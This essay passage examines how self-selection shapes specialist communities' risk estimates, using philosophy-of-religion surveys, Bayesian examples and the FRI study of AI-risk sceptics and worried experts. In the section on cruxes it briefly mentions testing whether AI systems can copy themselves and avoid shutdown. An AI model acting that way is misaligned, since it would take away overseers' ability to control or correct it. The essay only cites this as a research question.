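Philosophy of religion has a similar dispute over whether its specialists are more often theists because they know better arguments for God's existence or because religious people are more likely to choose the subject. The 2009 PhilPapers survey covered 931 professional philosophers. Of the 47 specialists in philosophy of religion, 72.3% accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 11.6% of the other philosophers. In the 2020 survey, the figures were about 70% for the specialists and 19% for philosophers as a whole.

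In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had specialised and how their beliefs had changed. About 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason for choosing the field, while 33% mentioned philosophical interest. Only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread their faith. Seventeen people had moved from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, often as undergraduates, and 13 had moved the other way.

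Adriano Mannino, quoted in Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*, used an apparently earlier version of these results to argue that selection explains the theist majority. More people had lost belief than gained it, so he thought expertise did not favour theism. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, objects that most respondents were theists, so there were more people who could lose belief than who could gain it.

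De Cruz's published figures make it possible to check this for the 118 respondents who were theists, atheists or agnostics when surveyed. If nobody changed more than once, 86 of them started as believers and 32 as nonbelievers. Twelve of the 86 believers (14%) lost their belief, and 11 of the 32 nonbelievers (34%) became believers. So nonbelievers were more than twice as likely to change as believers, although slightly more believers changed.

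Rasmussen is right that the raw counts mislead, but the higher rate doesn't show that the arguments favour theism either. People who became religious may have chosen the specialty for that reason, and people who lost their faith may have moved to another branch of philosophy, where De Cruz would not have surveyed them.

Mannino's main conclusion holds despite the objection. The changes in both directions nearly cancel out, leaving 85 theists among the 118 specialists instead of 86, so their studies can't explain much of the gap in religious belief between them and other philosophers. This relies on people's memories and on volunteers De Cruz recruited through a mailing list and blogs, but the gap is so large that moderate errors would not matter.

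Only 11 of the 85 theists (13%) had once been nonbelievers, while 55% of the effective altruists who chose the long-term future had changed priority. This may be because many people grow up with an opinion about God, but few grow up with one about AI. Selection by belief is probably strongest where people form their beliefs long before they choose a field.

### How to separate the causes

Effective altruists usually encounter the arguments about AI and the people who believe them at the same time, so the surveys can show that many members acquired their priority after joining, but not whether they did so by learning something or by conforming. The Harvard study has the same problem, though it covers only one evening.

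An introductory course with more applicants than places would offer a better test. Before the course began, researchers could ask applicants, and similar people who had not applied, how likely they think several catastrophes are. Any difference between the two groups would measure selection. The researchers could then allocate places by lottery and question everyone again after one and five years, including people who had dropped out. Winners and losers of the lottery would see the same news about AI, so a later difference between them would come from taking part.

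To separate learning from conformity, the researchers could assign some participants to read the arguments alone and others to discuss them with committed members. If only the second group became more worried, contact with the members would matter more than the arguments. Some people in each group should also read the best objections, because hearing only one side can persuade people whether or not that side is right. The researchers could also have some participants answer in front of the group and the rest anonymously, which would show how many people just say what others expect.

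Such a study would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if taking part raised the share of people who rank AI first from 20% to 30%. Researchers would also have to keep in touch with the applicants who lost the lottery. Some of these applicants would join the movement anyway through a local group or an online forum, which would make the measured effect of taking part smaller than the real one.

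## How far to discount a specialist community's estimate

Until someone runs such a study, outsiders have to decide how much to trust specialists without knowing how far selection explains their agreement. In an invented example, an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain risk is the greatest one humanity faces, then hears that the community working on it ranks it first. The community would have a 95% chance of ranking it first if it is the greatest risk, but selection might give them an 80% chance of doing so even if it isn't.

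In 1,000 cases like this, the risk is the greatest in 100, and the community says so in 95 of them. It also says so in 720 of the other 900. The claim is true in 95 of the 815 cases in which the community makes it, so the outsider's probability should rise only from 10% to about 12%. A less biased community might make the false claim in 20% of the 900 cases, or 180. Its claim would raise the outsider's probability to about 35%.

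In this example, selection weakens the community's testimony but doesn't make it evidence against the claim. Even if the community would always rank its risk first, the probability would stay at 10%. The probability would fall below 10% only if the community were more likely to make the claim when it was false, and selection gives no reason to expect that. Someone who had trusted the community and moved to 35% should drop to 12% on learning how biased it is.

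An outsider learns more from a biased community's denials than from its warnings. If the first community said its risk was not the greatest, the outsider's probability that it is the greatest should fall from 10% to about 3%. For the same reason, an asteroid specialist who calls asteroids a minor danger deserves more attention than one who calls them a major danger.

It is hard to know how often a community would falsely claim that its own danger is the greatest, but it helps to look at how many other communities make the same claim. Suppose ten communities each work on a different danger, one of the ten dangers is the greatest, and the community working on that one always says so. If all ten claim first place, each has a 10% chance of being right, but if only two do, each of those two has a 50% chance. The self-selection argument is therefore strongest if every community puts its own danger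 first, as in the 2014 thought experiment. The survey evidence doesn't support that assumption, since most LessWrong readers named something other than AI, and the nuclear specialists in the 2022 tournament may have put AI above nuclear war.

All these probabilities concern a community's ranking of its risk as the greatest, not its arguments. An outsider who can check a calculation doesn't need to know why its author took up the subject. If the calculation is too technical to check, the outsider has to rely on testimony again.

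### Selected arguments

One forecaster who is sceptical of AI risk argues that selection affects arguments as well as people, because more effort goes into finding and spreading arguments for AI risk than arguments against it. If so, an outsider can't avoid the selection effect by ignoring who believes a claim and looking only at the arguments. People who think the danger is negligible usually work on something else. Similarly, few atheists campaign against religion, and those who do have often left one or consider it among the world's worst problems.

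Suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side of a question. Believers have found 15 of theirs, and the few people who argue against them have found five. A fair-minded reader who studies everything in print will count three arguments in favour for every one against, although the two sides are equally strong.

*In group "consensus" could just be selection effects* suggests that selection effects are a greater danger when the arguments are qualitative, and that effective altruists seem not to appreciate how qualitative the case for worrying about existential risk is. Its examples include the arguments for instrumental convergence and for the claim that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal. Researchers can repeat a measurement they doubt, but they have no procedure that reveals an objection nobody has thought of. Noosphere89 concludes that selection effects are so hard to reduce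 that arguments can provide only very limited evidence.

An AI safety advocate replied to the forecaster that every widespread claim faces some selection. People probably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, because they are more cumbersome, but people can still judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. The advocate added that people have argued about AI risk for decades, with many on both sides. In that situation, selection means that a reader needs a few more minutes to find all the main arguments, but the reader can still become confident if those arguments look strong enough.

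The objection is serious because people who disbelieve in AI risk avoid working on it. The example about syllables leaves this out, since disbelief isn't why people avoid long sentences. But the advocate is right that a reader can often correct the imbalance by looking up the best critics. This works well for a narrow question on which both sides have written at length, such as whether an AI would resist attempts to switch it off. AI companies also have a financial interest in good arguments that their products are safe, so the imbalance is probably smaller now than when only a few enthusiasts discussed the subject.

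The forecaster's objection applies most strongly to the overall probability of catastrophe. That number depends on dozens of judgements, and critics may never have examined some of them. A reader can still allow for the difference in effort between the community and its critics. If years of well-funded work have produced only weak arguments for a danger, the reader should worry less. A strong objection a critic thought of in an afternoon deserves extra weight, because more work would probably have turned up others.

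### When a group deserves extra weight

Members of a specialist community must also decide whether to trust their colleagues more than everyone else. Much of the theory starts from a result by Robert Aumann. He showed that rational people must agree if they have the same priors (their beliefs before seeing any evidence) and if each person's estimate and rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and adds that the assumption of identical priors is problematic in practice.

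The theorem implies that a difference in knowledge can't by itself explain a lasting public disagreement. Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagree about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. People who side with Yudkowsky sometimes answer that Zuckerberg hasn't studied the arguments. But if Zuckerberg believed study alone explained the difference, he would raise his estimate as soon as he heard Yudkowsky's. He presumably thinks Yudkowsky started from different assumptions or reasons badly. Yudkowsky's decades of work are evidence for a high estimate, but informed people hear about that work and don't change their estimates, which is evidence against one.

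An economist involved in effective altruism long assumed that its members should defer to each other no more than to anyone else, but then used an invented example to work out an exception. In the example, half of a population initially gives a claim a probability of 1/3, and the other half gives it 1/2. One person then researches the claim, with a 10% chance of finding grounds to raise her estimate by 1/6, a 10% chance of finding grounds to lower it by 1/6, and an 80% chance of finding nothing useful. Afterwards she puts the probability at 1/2.

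She may have been a sceptic who found supporting evidence or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so people who know only her final answer should raise their own estimates by a ninth of 1/6, or about two percentage points. Someone who knows that she used to be a sceptic should raise theirs by the full 1/6, or 17 points, while someone who knows that she was always an enthusiast should leave theirs unchanged.

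Long-standing members of a movement often know this kind of history, which would take outsiders a lot of time to learn. By this reasoning, members may give their group's view extra weight on questions where the group began with ordinary opinions and changed them after doing research. On questions where the group was unusual from the beginning, they should move towards everyone else's view. The many effective altruists who remember switching from global poverty to AI are an example of the first case, while people who joined because they already feared AI are an example of the second.

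The same idea gives outsiders a rough way to discount a community's estimate. Suppose members put a risk at 2% when they joined and put it at 6% now, while an outsider puts it at 0.1%. If the outsider believes that the members learned something, the outsider should adopt their threefold increase. That would raise the outsider's estimate to about 0.3%, still far below the members' 6%.

All this assumes that the members changed their minds because of evidence. Unlike the invented researcher, real members may want to please their friends. One critic also objected that an unusual starting point can turn out to be good. Effective altruists tend by temperament to take science-fiction possibilities seriously, and some of those possibilities have since come true. The economist answered that outsiders can see this record too, so members would have to explain why outsiders give it too little weight.

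The economist accepts that members can't claim private knowledge about everything. Some people expect AI to make the world economy grow explosively soon, and their reasoning is public. If they were right, investors would have a strong incentive to find out why they expect this. When a disagreement persists even though outsiders could profit from resolving it, private knowledge is a less plausible explanation.

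Another reason members sometimes give for trusting their group is that it weighs evidence much as they do, so its conclusion approximates the one they would reach with more time. This is a sensible way to save time, but it repeats any mistake that the member and the group share.

Members of a specialist community can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose someone thinks a risk has a 10% chance of being the greatest threat to humanity, reads an essay that is three times as likely to exist if that is true as if it is false, and moves to 25%. Two friends then say they agree. If the reader treats each friend's agreement as new evidence as strong as the essay, the probability rises to 75%. But if the friends have only read the same essay, it should rise only slightly above 25%, to reflect that two more people checked the reasoning. The problem gets worse if the reader wrote the essay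 or recommended it to the friends.

Members of a group can also defer to one another in a circle. One member guesses 10%, five colleagues who know less adopt the figure, and the first member becomes more confident because five people agree. Members can partly prevent this by writing down their own estimates before they hear anyone else's, and by later saying whether they are giving that estimate or a revised one.

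### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters may have kept disagreeing because they spent too little time considering each other's reasons. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

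Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. For the main question, Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

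| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

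The final estimates for 2100 were still about 20 percentage points apart. The worried group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but little of that fall was due to the sceptics. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

If ignorance of the arguments explained the gap, the gap should have narrowed much more than it did. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues call moderate evidence that a lack of engagement or understanding didn't cause the disagreement. Their conclusion seems right for these 22 people, but the team had picked people who disagreed strongly, and sceptics who are easy to persuade would probably have changed their minds before the project began. The result is therefore weak evidence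 about AI researchers who have never read the arguments, some of whom might become more worried if they did.

It does weaken two common dismissals: that sceptics would agree if they read enough, and that believers have never met a good critic.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

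Rosenberg and colleagues also give an example of how informative the better questions were. A sceptic who starts at 1% might move to 3.4% if an event with a 20% chance happens, and to 0.4% if it doesn't. The rise is proportionally large but leaves the sceptic far below the worried group. They observe that people who knew of a question likely to settle most of their disagreement would already disagree less. Each side's possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to its present estimate. If both sides give the event the same probability, they therefore can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average.

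Much of the disagreement was about how the world works in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on a podcast, sorts such differences into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. In FRI's project, the main differences were about causes, such as whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals and whether society would respond in time. More facts about current AI would settle only part of the disagreement.

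Adversarial collaborations on other subjects rarely end in agreement either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in them said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The failure to converge on AI risk is therefore not a sign that the people who study it are unusually stubborn.

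Both sides in FRI's project said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because, if trusted peers did, it would suggest that surprising information had come to light, but they acknowledge that social influence could also explain it. If everyone waits for their peers to update first, good evidence may take a long time to change anyone's estimate.

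An outsider who can't choose between the groups might average their estimates, but the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean is about 1.5%.

Averaging probabilities can also mislead someone deciding what to do. Suppose the worried group thinks a safety project would remove a tenth of a 20% risk, a gain of two percentage points, and the sceptics think it would remove a hundredth of a 0.12% risk, which is almost nothing. If each group is equally likely to be right, the expected gain is about one point. Averaging the risks and the effects separately and then multiplying the averages would give only about half a point.

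### Whom else to ask

Outsiders can reduce the effect of self-selection by asking people who took up the subject for other reasons, or who never took it up. They could ask specialists in nuclear war, climate or disease to rank every danger except their own, so that loyalty to their field can't raise its rank. But an epidemiologist may know no more about AI than a layperson does, and may regard it as a rival for funding. Specialists in different fields can also belong to the same movement, as many of the tournament's experts did, so it would help to recruit them through professional societies instead of organisations concerned with existential risk.

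Generalists with a good forecasting record have no field to defend, but they may know too little about AI. They tend to expect slow change, which works on most questions but would fail for an abrupt catastrophe. Their advantage over specialists may also be smaller than is commonly believed. In the competition people usually cite, the organisers apparently combined the two groups' forecasts by different methods, and the groups did about equally well when both used prediction markets.

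Forecasters also often give numbers without full reasons. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* describes several examples, including forecasts for a DeepMind study of dangerous AI abilities. The published account of those forecasts lists a few points on which the forecasters disagreed but no complete argument or model. An outsider who can't see how a forecaster reached 0.1% can't tell whether the forecaster considered the danger and rejected it or never thought of it.

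Self-selection affects sceptical groups too. A talented forecaster who decides that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may give up forecasting to work on AI safety, which leaves a less worried group of forecasters. Some forecasters with excellent records give much higher estimates than the tournament's superforecasters, so an outsider should look at more than one group of forecasters.

People who changed their minds are useful witnesses because they didn't simply keep the opinion they arrived with. But people who come to share a community's fears are better known than those who lose them, so outsiders should compare rates of change in both directions, as with the philosophers of religion. They should also ask what prompted the change. Someone who can name the argument or experiment that changed their mind, and who stayed unconvinced for some time among people who already agreed with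 it, is a better witness than someone who changed soon after making new friends.

Testimony against interest is hard to identify. An AI company's warning about its own product seems to go against the company's interest, but it can also advertise how powerful the product is or lead to rules that burden smaller competitors. Once someone has made a statement, people can find an interest that fits almost any version of it. An outsider should therefore decide in advance which statements would harm each person's interests, and then give those statements extra weight.

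The number of people who endorse a warning can also mislead. If 2% of a group of 50,000 employees would sign any warning about AI, a letter will collect 1,000 signatures regardless of the evidence. The percentage of people who signed when given the chance is far more informative than the total.

Agreement between groups with different biases can be stronger evidence than any one group's opinion, provided that they formed their opinions separately. Suppose there is a 10% probability that a particular risk is the greatest, and three groups say that it is. Each group is twice as likely to say so if the claim is true as if it is false. If the groups are independent, their agreement raises the probability to 47%. If all three took their opinion from the same few writers, they count as one group and the probability rises only to 18%. Several of the groups that rank AI highly share some members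 and reading, so the strength of their agreement as evidence probably lies between those extremes.

### A more varied field

Changing who belongs to a community is the alternative to correcting its estimate from outside. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential-risk centres in Oxford and Cambridge, argue that the field is too uniform. They say its members are similar, to varying degrees, in income, class, ideology, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality, religion and professional background, and that analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors provide much of the money.

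Adding similar people to a field would not remove the errors they share. Suppose 100 researchers estimate a risk, and each makes an individual error of about a factor of ten. If those errors are independent, averaging the estimates on a log scale reduces the error to a factor of about 1.3. But if all 100 also share a mistaken assumption that makes the risk look ten times too high, the average will still be about ten times too high. Only people who might reject the assumption can correct this error, and selection by belief tends to keep them out of the field.

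Cremer and Kemp make four proposals:

- Study the probability of extinction separately from how bad extinction would be and which futures are desirable.
- State the moral and factual assumptions behind each analysis.
- Borrow newer methods from climate science and disaster research, which consider how hazards combine and how vulnerable societies are.
- Bring people with different values and ways of thinking into the field, and let ordinary citizens judge its policy recommendations.

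The first two would help outsiders discount an estimate accurately. If a report combines a probability with a judgement about what humanity's future ought to contain, a reader who rejects the judgement can't tell how far to discount the probability. Separating them would also show which part of a disagreement comes from values, where knowing more about AI gives a specialist no special authority.

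Cremer and Kemp support the fourth proposal partly with work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a less diverse group of individually more accurate ones. The simulated problem-solvers could tell when one solution was better than another, so the group could adopt the best one. Nobody can score estimates of human extinction that way, and a diverse group might simply go on disagreeing, as FRI's participants did. A diverse group would still raise more objections, which matters if the main problem is that sceptics don't usually bother to write theirs down.

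New members would also select themselves. A field that advertised for sociologists and engineers from more countries would mostly attract those who already worried about extinction. It could offset this by paying people who had no previous interest in the subject, or who were known to have doubts about it, to spend a year testing its central claims.

Citizens' assemblies come closer to avoiding the problem, because organisers usually choose the members by lot. But some of those chosen will decline, and the rest depend on the specialists the organisers invite to speak, so one kind of selection partly replaces another. An assembly is better suited to deciding which risks are worth taking than to estimating how large they are. Cremer and Kemp report that citizens' concern and readiness to act often increase when they study an issue together, so critics of the specialists have little reason to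 expect an assembly to make the public calmer.
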